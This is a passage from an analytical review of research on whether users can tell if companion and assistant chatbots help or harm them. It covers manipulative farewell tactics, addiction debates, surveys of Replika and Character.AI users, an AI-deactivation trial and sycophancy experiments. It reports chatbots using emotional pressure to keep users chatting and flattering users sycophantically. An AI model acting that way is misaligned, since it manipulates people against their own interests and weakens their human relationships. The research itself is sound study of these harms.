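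All five kinds of pressure kept people longer, but not because they were having fun. In a third experiment, the hint about one more thing made people much more curious (68 points out of 100, against about 51 after a neutral farewell) but did not make them expect more enjoyment from continuing. Some of the extra messages were complaints, and others were polite attempts to leave. About three quarters of the people who wrote again after a pressuring reply repeated that they were leaving.

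After the hint, people stayed for 98 seconds on average, compared with 16 after a neutral farewell. The hint held people longest and didn't make them want to quit, so De Freitas and colleagues suggest that it escapes notice. But readers rated it, like all the other tactics, as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. They seem to have recognised the pressure and not minded it much, which is reasonable if it delays them by a minute or two.

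The experiments therefore show that staying longer is poor evidence of enjoyment, let alone benefit. Nobody measured whether users came back the next day, and the cruder tactics might drive them away. Other features encourage return visits more directly. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection* describes chatbots that unlock new abilities for frequent visitors, or that seem to need the user to check on them every day. A user who opens an app each morning because she feels responsible for her companion is returning for a reason unrelated to whether it benefits her.

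### Whether it is an addiction

Some people keep going back to a chatbot that they don't believe helps them. *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, 2022) describes users of the companion app Replika who pursued a relationship with it while saying that it harmed their mental health. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) identifies three patterns in 334 Reddit entries in which people described their chatbot use as addictive: escaping into role-play, attachment to a companion, and endless questioning in pursuit of knowledge. *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* (Neuroscience News) describes another set of 318 posts, in which teenagers wanted to continue but felt bad about how much they chatted. Some had quit and then returned days or weeks later.

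These people want to use the chatbot but know that this doesn't mean it is good for them. Like the Reddit posts about flattery, their posts cannot show how common the problem is, because the researchers looked for people who complained of it.

Researchers disagree about what to call such cases. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) argue that heavy chatbot use fits the framework of behavioral addiction, the category psychiatrists use for gambling. They rely mainly on early clinical observations of vulnerable people.

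The most direct challenge comes from a review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, which Dolan (2026) describes in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*. They examined 12 studies of social robots and chatbots against strict definitions. A chatbot counts as an attachment figure only if the user wants to stay close to it, turns to it in distress, misses it when apart, and relies on it as a secure base for exploring the world. Use counts as problematic only if it involves a loss of control, neglect of other parts of life, or carrying on despite harm. The studies showed that people form bonds that matter to them, but did not establish that these bonds amount to true attachment or a distinct addiction.

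That finding is about the evidence, and it leaves open whether some users are addicted. The review covers work up to 2025 and does not claim to include every study. The team had also lost the records of its original search and had to check the sources again. De Freitas, by contrast, argues that attachment theory fits AI companions well, according to the HBS AI Institute. Some behavior does match parts of the definition of attachment. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users grieve when an update changes their companion's personality. This grief meets the test of distress at separation, but it is little evidence of whether the companion gives anyone the confidence to try new things.

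The strict definitions are useful because how often someone returns to a chatbot doesn't show whether it is good for them. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that similar amounts of use can reflect casual enjoyment, occasional reassurance or heavy reliance on the chatbot to manage distress. A woman who talks to a companion chatbot every evening but happily skips it when a friend calls is in a different position from one who ignores the call to keep chatting.

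A user's argument can fail even if she isn't addicted. Most of the people in Kirk and colleagues' trial were probably far from addicted, but the warm chatbot still made them want more AI company without doing them more good. If Johansson gave up ChatGPT for a week, missing it would show that she wants it, but whether she slept worse would be better evidence of whether it helps her.

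## What heavy companion users report and what follow-up studies find

Most of the trials described so far lasted a few weeks and gave people a chatbot they had not chosen. The people most attached to companion chatbots chose their own, and many have used them for a year or more. Researchers have studied these users mainly through interviews, online posts and surveys. In interviews, they mostly say the chatbot has helped them, but surveys find lower well-being among people who use chatbots for company than among other users. Both can be true, because someone can be worse off than other users and still better off than they would be without the chatbot.

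### Interviews with current users

In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 heavy users of Replika and 15 of ChatGPT. Heavy use meant more than three hours a week for at least a month. Fourteen of the Replika users mainly wanted company, while 13 of the ChatGPT users mainly wanted help with tasks.

All 15 Replika users reported benefits to their mental health. A 41-year-old woman who had become isolated during her divorce called the effect "pretty immediate and pretty powerful". A 40-year-old woman with a visible disability had struggled for years to leave her home. She and her Replika wrote a plan for going out, which included texting the Replika if she needed help.

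The second woman has good reason to credit the plan because her problem, like Lynch's trouble with arguments, had lasted for years. A plan written with a friend might have worked as well, though. The first woman, like Johansson, started at a low point, so her improvement is weaker evidence of a lasting benefit.

About a third of the 30 users also described harms. One man said his family and friends would think he was crazy if they knew about his Replika. A ChatGPT user felt she had become lazy and could no longer think for herself, so she began watching how her young son used it.

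The woman who had trouble leaving home also had nightmares for several days after her Replika brought up sexualised violence and she could not change the subject. She decided that hurtful remarks like this were "not them" but came from "programming they don't control". She credited her companion with the help and blamed the programming for the harm, although the same program produced both. A user who reasons this way can have several bad experiences without thinking less of her companion.

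The 15-out-of-15 result is inconclusive because people who get nothing from Replika are unlikely to spend three hours a week on it. The researchers also found some of their participants in online groups for users. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) likewise recruited 18 active users for interviews through communities that included a forum called "I Love My Replika". Interviews like these can show what kinds of benefit are possible, but not how many new users will get them.

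Researchers who study complaints find much worse experiences. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) describes Reddit users who called themselves addicted to Character.AI, an app for chatting with user-created characters. Some posted screenshots showing 19 hours of use in a day, and one had skipped classes to chat. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), a teenager recalled being confident and getting straight A's before a decline.

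These users apply the outcome-based rule of thumb in reverse, by blaming the chatbot for what has gone wrong since they started using it. This can mislead them too, because a teenager who is becoming depressed may lose interest in school and spend more time with a chatbot even if the chatbot did not cause the depression.

### A rare benefit that averages can hide

Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. According to Sumability's *Stanford Survey*, a summary of the work, 90 per cent of them were lonely and 43 per cent were severely or very severely so. Three per cent, or about 30 students, said Replika had helped them avoid suicidal thoughts. Others felt dependent on it for their mental health.

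The survey had no comparison group, so it can't confirm that these 30 students would have been worse off without Replika. But a student who opened the app while thinking about suicide, and stopped thinking about it during the conversation, would have some evidence that the app had helped. If even a few of the 30 were right, the benefit to them was very large, but it would barely change the average well-being of a thousand people. A study that finds no average benefit therefore doesn't show that these students were mistaken.

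### Mixed answers from a broader sample

In *The Rise of AI Companions* (not the Imagining the Digital Future Center's report of the same name), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. They recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, so they relied less on enthusiasts than the interviewers did. Participants had to have used the app for more than a month and talked to at least three characters. Half had used it for over a year, but average use was only around half an hour a day, so many were not heavy users.

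The researchers asked participants to describe in their own words how the chatbots had affected them, for better and for worse. The benefits people mentioned were comfort, company, entertainment and practice at conversation. One wrote that the characters "help me sort out my panic attacks better than humans do". Participants also mentioned harms: withdrawal from other people ("I do not talk to my husband anymore," one wrote), lost sleep and dependence.

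Some people reported no negative effects. One said this was because they didn't take the chats too seriously or spend long on them. That is a sensible reason to expect little harm, but the person was inferring the app's effect from how they use it rather than observing it. Others reported both benefit and harm, such as a married user who felt addicted to the characters but said they helped in tough times.

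Some of the answers are weak evidence about the people who wrote them. One answer was that AI companions "can provide a listening ear", and another was that over-reliance on chatbots reduces real-world connections. These read like general opinions, which people could hold without having experienced either effect.

### Lower well-being among companion users

The same survey measured well-being with six questions, on a seven-point scale, about satisfaction with life, good feelings, bad feelings, loneliness, support from other people, and a sense of belonging. People who used Character.AI mainly for company scored 0.47 points lower than people who used it mainly for entertainment or practical help, or out of curiosity. Single people scored lower than people with a partner by the same amount in the same analysis.

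Zhang and colleagues conclude that well-being is lower the more intensely people use chatbots for company, but their figures support a weaker claim. Among people with other main purposes, well-being was 0.29 points higher for each step up the researchers' scale of intensity. Among companion users, the slope was lower by 0.30, which leaves −0.01, or practically nothing. The gap between the two groups was wider at high intensity because the other intensive users were happier, while intensive companion users were about as happy as less intensive ones. (The scale also counted pride in using chatbots and regret if they disappeared, so it partly measured enthusiasm.)

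Companion users' well-being was about 0.31 points lower for each step up the self-disclosure scale, which measures how comfortable people felt telling a chatbot personal things. Self-disclosure had little relation to well-being among people who used chatbots for other purposes.

Confiding in a chatbot might make people feel worse, but people who already feel bad also have more to confide. Researchers examined the most self-revealing conversations in chat histories that some participants donated. About 61 per cent involved emotional distress and 18 per cent involved suicidal thoughts. Many of these people were probably distressed before they confided in a chatbot.

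### Two explanations for the gap

One explanation for the lower scores is that companion chatbots do people no good, or even harm them, and users who report a benefit are mistaken. The other is that unhappy people are more likely to choose companions, and they are right that they would be worse off without them. The notation from the first section shows why a single survey cannot decide between these. Let T be the effect of using a chatbot for company, and Y(0) a person's well-being without that company. Then

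gap = average T among companion users + difference in Y(0) between companion users and others.

The last term is the gap that would exist even if nobody used a chatbot for company. With these invented figures, both explanations produce exactly the gap that Zhang and colleagues found.

| Explanation | Companion users without chatbot company | Companion users as they are | Other users | Gap | Effect of the company |
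|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users misjudge a harm | 4.73 | 4.53 | 5.00 | −0.47 | −0.20 |
| Lonely people choose well | 4.33 | 4.53 | 5.00 | −0.47 | +0.20 |

There is good evidence that lonely and unhappy people choose companion chatbots more often. In the Character.AI survey, people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use the app mainly for company and more willing to confide in it. In the survey by Manoli and colleagues, the 101 Replika users were more depressed than the 101 ChatGPT users (d = 0.37).

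The number of close ties also seems to account for part of the gap between companion users and others. The gap was 0.22 points when Zhang and colleagues controlled for close ties, compared with 0.47 when they did not, but the figures are not strictly comparable because the analysis that controlled for close ties also left out intensity of use. The well-being scale contributes too, because three of its six questions concern loneliness, support and belonging. People who turn to a chatbot because they lack company will score low on these from the first day they use it.

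*Nature Human Behaviour* published the survey in August 2026, and Stanford University announced it under the headline *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). A survey taken once cannot show that anyone's loneliness got worse. The 2025 version also didn't find a stronger link between companionship and low well-being among people with few close ties. The estimated difference was close to zero on all three measures of companionship.

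### The same users a year later

Surveying the same people twice can help, because researchers can compare users who were equally happy at the start. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. Most of the others had left Prolific, so the researchers could not contact them. By the second survey, 108 of the 439 had stopped using the app.

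If companions do lasting harm, people who used them more at the start should be worse off a year later than people who were equally happy at the start but used them less. The researchers split the association between early use and later well-being into two parts. The indirect part runs through later use. People who used the app a lot at the start tended to keep doing so, and heavier use at the second survey went with lower well-being. The direct part is the rest of the association. The table gives both parts in standard deviations of well-being for each standard deviation of use at the start. The totals are sums of the rounded figures.

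| Kind of use at the start | Direct part | Indirect part, through later use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Companionship, from users' own descriptions | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Self-disclosure | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.06 |

Only the indirect effects were statistically detectable, and they were tiny. An indirect effect of −0.03 is about 0.04 points on the seven-point scale, compared with the 0.47-point gap in the first survey. This suggests that most of the original gap did not come from rapid, continuing harm, and it is consistent with unhappy people choosing companions.

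The follow-up can detect only changes that happened after the first survey, so it doesn't show that companions are harmless. About half of the users had already been on Character.AI for more than a year by then. If the app had raised or lowered their well-being during that time, the effect would already be in their starting scores, and comparing people with equal starting scores would remove it.

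The indirect part is also weaker evidence of harm than it looks, because the researchers measured later use and later well-being in the same survey. As in the ChatGPT trial, an event such as losing a job could make someone both chat more and feel worse. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for factors including age, relationship status and earlier well-being, but none of these would capture a job lost during the year.

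The researchers' explanation, that chatbot use displaces human contact, has the same problem. People who used Character.AI more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person (a coefficient of −0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (about 0.14). Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about −0.02. But the researchers asked about time spent with other people only once, so they could not check whether it had fallen. Less human contact may instead lead to more chatbot use, for example when someone's friends move away.

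Average life satisfaction was 4.99 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second. At least part of this difference comes from who answered, because the first average appears to include everyone who took the first survey, and people who were less happy then were more likely to return for the second. The difference therefore does not show that the same people became less satisfied.

Among the 331 people who still used the app, the number who described their chatbot as some kind of companion rose from 173 in the first survey to 217 in the second. People who used the app more intensively at the start also tended to use it more for company later. Some users may therefore have decided the app was harmless as entertainment, then gradually begun using it for company without reconsidering that decision.

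### Loneliness as cause and effect

Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four English-speaking countries for a year to see whether loneliness and turning to chatbots for company influenced each other. Lonelier people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company later, and people who turned to chatbots for company tended to be lonelier later (described in Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*).

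The first finding supports self-selection, because the loneliness came before the chatbot use. The second is some evidence that users misjudge the chatbot's effect, at least if they believe it is making them less lonely over the months. If both relationships are causal, a lonely person could seek comfort from a chatbot, become a little lonelier, and then seek more comfort.

She would find this cycle hard to notice. Each conversation might cheer her up, as it did the students who texted a supportive bot for two weeks, and her growing wish to talk would seem to confirm that she needed the chatbot. But the study did not assign anyone to use a chatbot, so something else, such as a slowly failing marriage, could explain both findings.

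Yuan and colleagues used both interviews and a quasi-experiment based on social media posts. In a quasi-experiment, researchers compare people who took up something with similar people who didn't, without assigning anybody at random. Old posts show how people wrote before they had a companion, so researchers don't have to rely on memories of that time. The team's university summarised the results under the title *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*.

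If that summary is right, users could be correct that a chatbot comforts them but wrong about its longer-term effects. The evidence on longer-term effects is weaker than a randomised trial would provide, because people who look similar in their posts can differ in ways they never write about. People may also write more openly about distress after getting used to confiding in a chatbot, even if they feel no worse. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, says the effects depend heavily on context and warns users not to assume that what feels good now will help them in the long run.

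### How far the evidence settles the question

Of the two explanations for why companion users are less happy than others, self-selection has better support. Companion users had fewer close ties, Folk and Dunn found that loneliness came before companion use, and Zhang and colleagues found in a follow-up that the gap in well-being hardly grew over a year. Companion users' unhappiness is therefore not proof that companions harm them.

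Companion users are right about the benefit only if they are better off than they would have been without the chatbot, and none of the follow-ups found such a lasting gain. The small associations they did find mostly point towards harm. Randomised trials are better at separating cause from selection, and those of companionship-style chatbots have found brief comfort but little lasting effect on average. However, participants were paid to chat for minutes a day, so the results may not apply to someone who has relied on a companion for two years.

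The answer probably also varies between users. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) found that the psychological impact on users was most strongly linked to how much agency they saw in their companion, how much the one-sided relationship felt like a real one, and how engaged they were.

A more direct test would recruit heavy users who are willing to stop using their companions and ask a random half of them to do so for a few months. The first weeks would be hard to interpret, because those who stopped might feel terrible from losing something they were attached to. That distress would make the group who kept their companions look better off, even if the companions had never improved anyone's life, so researchers would have to keep measuring until it had passed.

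### What heavy users notice

Users notice this kind of distress. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companions, one user reported a panic attack after waking to find the site unavailable. Another wrote after a disruption, "For me, the character was dead." When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users complained that it temporarily brought the model back.

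Heavy users also often report dependence and loss of control. They can count their hours in an app, remember trying to stop, and notice that they stayed up late. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) found that one group of participants reported an 18 per cent rise in withdrawal-related dependence on AI over the study, and another group reported a similar rise in failing to cut down on their use. Phang and colleagues found that the heaviest users in the ChatGPT trial, who also reported growing dependence, socialised less by the end.

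Shame is easy to notice too, but it is an unreliable sign of harm. The man who hid his Replika from his family was afraid of what they would think, and their opinion could be wrong. Someone whose companion helps her through a bereavement may feel as much shame as someone who neglects his children to talk to his. Shame can also harm people if it stops them from talking to friends about something that matters to them.

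Some users report benefits that other people would consider harms. A divorced 43-year-old man told Manoli and colleagues that he stopped looking for human dates as soon as he started using Replika, because it gave him what he needed "without the hassle". He noticed the change, but whether it was good for him depends partly on what he wants from life and partly on whether he would otherwise have found a partner he was happy with, which he cannot know.

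Users mention flattery and changed beliefs much less often. Zhang and colleagues grouped the negative effects that Character.AI users described into themes such as lost time, dependence, isolation and unhealthy attachment. None of the themes was about a chatbot agreeing too readily or leading users to believe something false. The closest was distorted expectations of other people, as some users found humans disappointing after the attention they got from a bot.

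The questions were open-ended, so people may have named only what came to mind first, and someone who has adopted a false belief has no reason to list it as a harm. A few of the Replika users raised the problem in interviews. One, a 71-year-old retired social scientist, worried that "everything about her echoes everything from you". The 43-year-old had seen chatbots affirm the beliefs of people with psychotic tendencies, but he was describing other users in his online groups.

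## Whether users notice effects on their contact with other people

The Character.AI user who no longer talked to their husband noticed an obvious loss, but smaller losses are easier to overlook. For example, a woman who used to ring her mother to ask how long to roast a chicken, and then chat for ten minutes about the neighbours, might now ask ChatGPT instead. She remembers the good dinner she cooked but has no memory of a call that never happened, so she can easily overlook the lost contact with her mother.

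Each call also seems too trivial to count. If ChatGPT replaces two a week, she and her mother will have about a hundred fewer conversations a year, although she never decided to talk to her mother less.

Chatbot use can take the place of contact with other people, which researchers call displacement. This can happen when someone spends an evening talking to a companion chatbot instead of seeing friends. A chatbot can also displace contact by removing a reason to talk to someone, even if using it takes almost no time. But chatbot use could also increase contact, because someone who finishes her work sooner has more time for her friends.

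Office workers seem able to recognise that AI can displace contact with colleagues when researchers describe it to them. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave 248 Americans who use AI at work ten short descriptions of tasks, such as finding ideas for a presentation due that day. The worker had used AI in only some of the descriptions. Participants rated how much they would value, seek and use a colleague's feedback. They were less inclined to ask for help after using AI, especially with brainstorming, but more inclined to ask when colleagues could see the AI conversation in a shared workspace.

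People may behave differently in their own work, and asking colleagues less often is not always a loss, since a busy colleague may welcome fewer interruptions. Participants also read about working with AI and working without it only minutes apart, a comparison that someone who has brainstormed with AI all year doesn't have.

Hou, Muthusekaran and Man (2025), in *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT*, interviewed 17 computing undergraduates at seven North American universities. Students often responded to a classmate's question by sending them to ChatGPT, and some reported feeling increasingly isolated. The loss of contact is probably harder to notice when a student goes straight to ChatGPT instead of asking a friend first, because neither of them has a rejection to remember.

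### Two weeks without AI

To measure whether AI displaces contact with other people, researchers need to know how people behave without it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 Americans to give up AI assistants temporarily. All had used ChatGPT for at least a month and spent at least 15 minutes a day on it. About 85 per cent said they used AI most often for productivity. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2 per cent of their past chats, according to Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*.

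The researchers randomly assigned participants to a break of 14 days or one day. They gave the comparison group a short break to make the purpose of the study harder to guess and to keep dropout similar in the two groups. Participants installed a browser extension that blocked 36 AI websites and checked their ChatGPT accounts for new messages, including those sent from a phone. The researchers would not know if someone used a different assistant on their phone unless that person told them.

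| | 14-day break | One-day break |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 306 | 319 |
| Completed the final survey | 263 (86%) | 237 (74%) |
| Kept fully to the break, among those who completed it | 214 (81%) | 217 (92%) |
| Bonus for keeping to the break | $80 | $5.71 |

Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more among people who took a 14-day break from AI than among those who took a one-day break. People on the longer break also met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Two weeks after they were free to use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The researchers found no effect on mood or general well-being at either point.

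The loneliness result is fairly uncertain. The published figures imply a confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.19 for the first estimate and 0.03 to 0.30 for the second. The true effect could therefore be tiny, and there is no good evidence that it grew. Zhao and colleagues chose the size of the study to detect effects of at least 0.30. When a study can only just detect an effect, estimates that reach statistical significance tend to be too large. Loneliness was also one of several main outcomes, which made it more likely that at least one would reach significance by chance.

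The researchers also departed from their preregistered analysis. They had planned to compare scores at the end of the break, adjusted for scores at the start, but their main analysis used every survey wave and adjusted for demographic characteristics. An analysis closer to the original plan, with weights to correct for dropout, gave estimates of similar size and direction. This similarity makes it less likely that the change in method produced the result, but it doesn't make the estimate much more certain.

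Unequal dropout is a more serious concern. People in the one-day group had little money at stake, and a quarter of them did not finish. If those whose social lives were improving were too busy for more surveys, the results would make a one-day break look worse than it was. Weighting can correct only for differences the researchers measured. Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the study left out anyone who valued it more than that.

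Still, the direction of the effect is plausible. In the student trial that UBC described, one daily exchange of texts with a stranger reduced loneliness, so losing small exchanges could matter. Zhang and colleagues' follow-up of Character.AI users also linked heavier chatbot use with less human contact. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports a four-week experiment from the research network CESifo with more than 12,000 French adults, which suggests that people can feel good about talking to a chatbot but end up lonelier.

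The break reduced loneliness more among people who had been using AI for longer, while their daily hours mattered less. If that pattern is real, a user who reassures herself that she spends only 20 minutes a day on ChatGPT is using the wrong measure, because 20 minutes is long enough to ask all the questions she used to ask her mother and her colleagues.

### What participants noticed

Some participants described what they did instead of using AI during the break, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. In their written answers, 41.5 per cent described a change for the better and 42.3 per cent described little or no change.

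The effect may have been too small for the people who saw no change to notice. For example, on a loneliness questionnaire with 20 questions, four possible answers to each, and a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of 0.10 standard deviations would be one point, or one answer moving from "sometimes" to "rarely". Few people would notice that in themselves. Some of those who reported an improvement may have had a good fortnight for other reasons, or felt that two weeks without AI should have done them good.

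Users can also more easily notice whom they turn to during a break from AI than notice, while still using it, whom they have stopped asking. Participants' written answers therefore don't show that they were aware of any displacement before the break. The paper's main text doesn't mention asking participants to predict the effect, so the experiment can't show whether users underestimate it. Zhao and colleagues could have tested this by asking participants before the break how lonely they expected to feel at the end of it.

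In an earlier trial, reported in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They asked participants directly how much the activity helped or harmed their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends. Participants also completed separate questionnaires on loneliness and on social health, which includes a sense of belonging in one's community.

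In a trial with 183 people, Replika had no detectable overall effect on social health or loneliness. However, participants who saw it as more humanlike reported larger effects, good or bad, on their social lives, so their answers may partly reflect how they saw the chatbot. Their reports could still be accurate, because some people's gains could have cancelled out other people's losses. A trial of this size could also easily miss an effect as small as the one in the deactivation experiment.

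### Comparing friends with a chatbot

Even if a chatbot doesn't reduce the time users spend with other people, it might make that time less satisfying. Ibrahim and colleagues investigated this in five studies, published in May 2026, with a total of 3,075 Americans.

Researchers first asked 228 people what kinds of support they would want when discussing a personal situation. People thought emotional support, recognition of their strengths, and certainty about what to do were more important from someone close to them than from AI. They wanted information from both about equally.

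Another 391 people discussed a situation of their own with a sycophantic or neutral version of GPT-4o. They rated the sycophantic version higher for emotional support (d = 0.54), recognition (d = 0.73) and certainty (d = 0.39), but not detectably higher for information (d = 0.07). It was therefore better at giving people what they mainly wanted from friends and family. An extra step removed any validating language from the neutral version's replies, so its users got less approval than most people get from a chatbot.

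A single conversation also affected what people expected from others. In the third study, 592 people talked to one of the two versions, then thought about discussing the same situation with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make that person understand (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (d = 0.27). The woman whose sister forgot her birthday might feel this way if a chatbot had sympathised immediately, whereas her husband might first ask what she had said to her sister.

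In the fourth study, which lasted three weeks, researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their reasoning, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics on which too much agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterward than people who used the neutral one. They also became almost as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from friends and family. But they were less satisfied with their real social interactions.

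| Result | Sycophantic chatbot | Neutral chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real social interactions (out of 7) | 5.51 | 5.70 |
| How much more understood they felt by people than by the chatbot (points) | 0.13 | 0.56 |

The difference in satisfaction was small (d = 0.26), and the researchers had registered it as an exploratory outcome. The two groups did not differ detectably in how much time they spent with other people or in one of the study's main outcomes, the change in how understood they felt by others.

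The study cannot show whether the sycophantic chatbot made people's social lives worse than they would have been without AI. The researchers asked about social satisfaction in weekly surveys, but the group with no chatbot completed only the first and last surveys of the study. The sycophantic chatbot may have lowered satisfaction, or the neutral one may have raised it. The researchers did compare general well-being with the no-chatbot group, and chatbot users did slightly better, if anything. The three chatbot styles did not differ on that measure.

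### Whether the standard of comparison shifted

Ibrahim and colleagues think people's standard of comparison shifted. A friend may be as understanding as ever but seem less so beside a chatbot that always appears to understand. In their analysis, the smaller gap between how understood participants felt by people and by the chatbot accounted for 41 per cent of the difference in social satisfaction. Feeling understood by the chatbot did not by itself explain the difference.

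This analysis is weaker evidence than it seems. The gap combines two ratings, how understood someone feels by other people and how understood they feel by the chatbot. Sycophancy raised the rating for the chatbot. People who feel understood by their friends will also tend to enjoy their friends' company, whatever they think of the chatbot. The gap can therefore be related to both sycophancy and social satisfaction even if the chatbot does not change how people see their friends. This would also explain why the rating for the chatbot alone did not account for the difference.

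The third study supports the idea better because it randomly assigned people to a sycophantic chatbot, which changed how much effort they expected it would take to talk to someone close to them. But it measured only their expectations, and the real conversation might have gone better than they feared.

Another possible explanation is that a sycophantic chatbot makes users think worse of the people they discuss with it. The researchers tested this with 1,099 more people, who described a conflict. Compared with the neutral version, the sycophantic one did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's point of view less. But each participant had only one conversation, so the effect might still appear after 12.

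In the fifth study, 500 people tried all three styles without labels and chose the one they would most like to continue talking to. The sycophantic style was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. The participants had exchanged only a few messages with each style, so they could not have observed any effect on their friendships.

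### What a user could have noticed

Zhao and colleagues' deactivation experiment found that people had more contact with others when they stopped using AI, while Ibrahim and colleagues found lower satisfaction with the same amount of contact. These results are compatible because Zhao and colleagues compared using AI with mostly not using it, while Ibrahim and colleagues compared two chatbots that people used for the same number of conversations. Any displacement of human contact would have been similar in both chatbot groups and mostly cancelled out.

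A user could check for a loss of contact by counting calls. The woman who used to ring her mother could use her phone's call log to compare how often they spoke before and after she started using ChatGPT. A fall in calls wouldn't prove that ChatGPT was responsible, since she may also have changed jobs or had a baby, but it would reveal a change she hadn't noticed. Her mother might notice first, because she would be getting fewer calls. A break from AI would show the woman whom she turns to without it, but an effect on loneliness as small as 0.10 would be hard to separate from the normal variation in how lonely she feels.

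A user who counted her conversations with friends would not discover that her standard for those conversations had shifted, because the number would stay the same. She might notice that evenings with her friends had become less satisfying, but Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts that she would blame her friends, because they are the obvious explanation. She would have little reason to suspect the chatbot, which had seemed understanding, so her opinion of it could rise while it was making her friendships less satisfying.

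Some users do notice an effect, such as the Character.AI users who told Zhang and colleagues that chatbots had raised their standards for close relationships. Higher standards can help someone whose partner treats her with contempt, but they are less fair to a friend who is tired after work and has his own problems to talk about. A user who finds such a friend disappointing can ask herself whether he listens less than he did a year ago or whether she now expects more.

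## How large a harm must be before a user can detect it

The woman who used to ring her mother can count her calls, but she has to judge whether she has become slightly lonelier or more anxious by how she feels. Her feelings also change from day to day for many other reasons, and this variation can hide a small effect. We can calculate how large an effect must be for the outcome-based rule of thumb to detect it.

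### Counting the days

Suppose Johansson tests ChatGPT more carefully than any ordinary user would. She tosses a coin every morning, talks to ChatGPT only if it lands heads, and scores her mood out of 100 every evening. Eventually she compares her scores from n days with ChatGPT and n days without it. Because she assigns the days at random, regression to the mean won't mislead her, but chance still could.

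Let σ be the standard deviation of a user's daily mood. The average mood over n days has a standard error of σ/√n, which is roughly how far it tends to fall from the user's true average. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n).

By convention, researchers accept a difference as real if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which would happen by chance only 5 per cent of the time. If the true effect were exactly that large, she would miss it in half of her attempts. To detect it in 80 per cent of them, the effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. If d is the effect divided by σ, then

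d = 2.80 × √(2/n), so n = 2 × 2.80² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d².

Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) provide a realistic value for σ in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*. They asked 209 adults to rate how peaceful, relaxed, excited and enthusiastic they had felt each day for a week. The same person's ratings varied from day to day with a standard deviation of about 11.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

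| Effect (d) | Effect in points, if σ is 11.5 | Days needed with the chatbot, and again without | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 11.5 | 16 | About a month |
| 0.5 | 5.8 | 63 | About four months |
| 0.2 | 2.3 | 392 | Just over two years |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1,570 | About eight and a half years |

An effect half as large takes four times as long to detect. Someone whose mood varies twice as much (twice the σ) also needs four times as many days. People differ widely in how much their mood varies. In *Heritability of Intraindividual Mean and Variability of Positive and Negative Affect*, a genetic study of daily mood over a month, the standard deviation of a person's positive mood averaged 0.48 points and ranged from 0.09 to 1.10 across people.

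The calculation assumes that each day's mood is independent of the last. But one bad day often leads to another, so two bad days in a row are weaker evidence of harm than two a month apart. *Daily emotional inertia and long-term subjective well-being among people living with HIV* found a day-to-day carryover of 0.38 for positive emotions and 0.45 for negative ones.

If Johansson used ChatGPT for one long stretch and then gave it up for another, this correlation, ρ, would multiply the days she needs by about (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). If ρ is 0.4, that factor is about 2.3, so she would need 147 days instead of 63, or 916 instead of 392. Tossing a coin each day to decide whether to use ChatGPT largely avoids the problem, because each good or bad spell will include days with and without it. But daily switching works only for effects that come and go within a day, so it would miss a friendship that fades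 over a year.

The d in this formula also differs from the d in most chatbot trials, which divide an effect by the standard deviation between people. In Moeck and colleagues' data, that was 16.0 points. In a trial with the same spread, a d of 0.2 would be an effect of 3.2 points, or 0.28 of one person's daily variation. Johansson would need about 200 days of each kind to detect it instead of 392, or about 470 if she used two long stretches. These conversions apply only to this measure of mood, and an average effect of 3.2 points might be 10 points for her or zero.

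### Noticing a change without a diary

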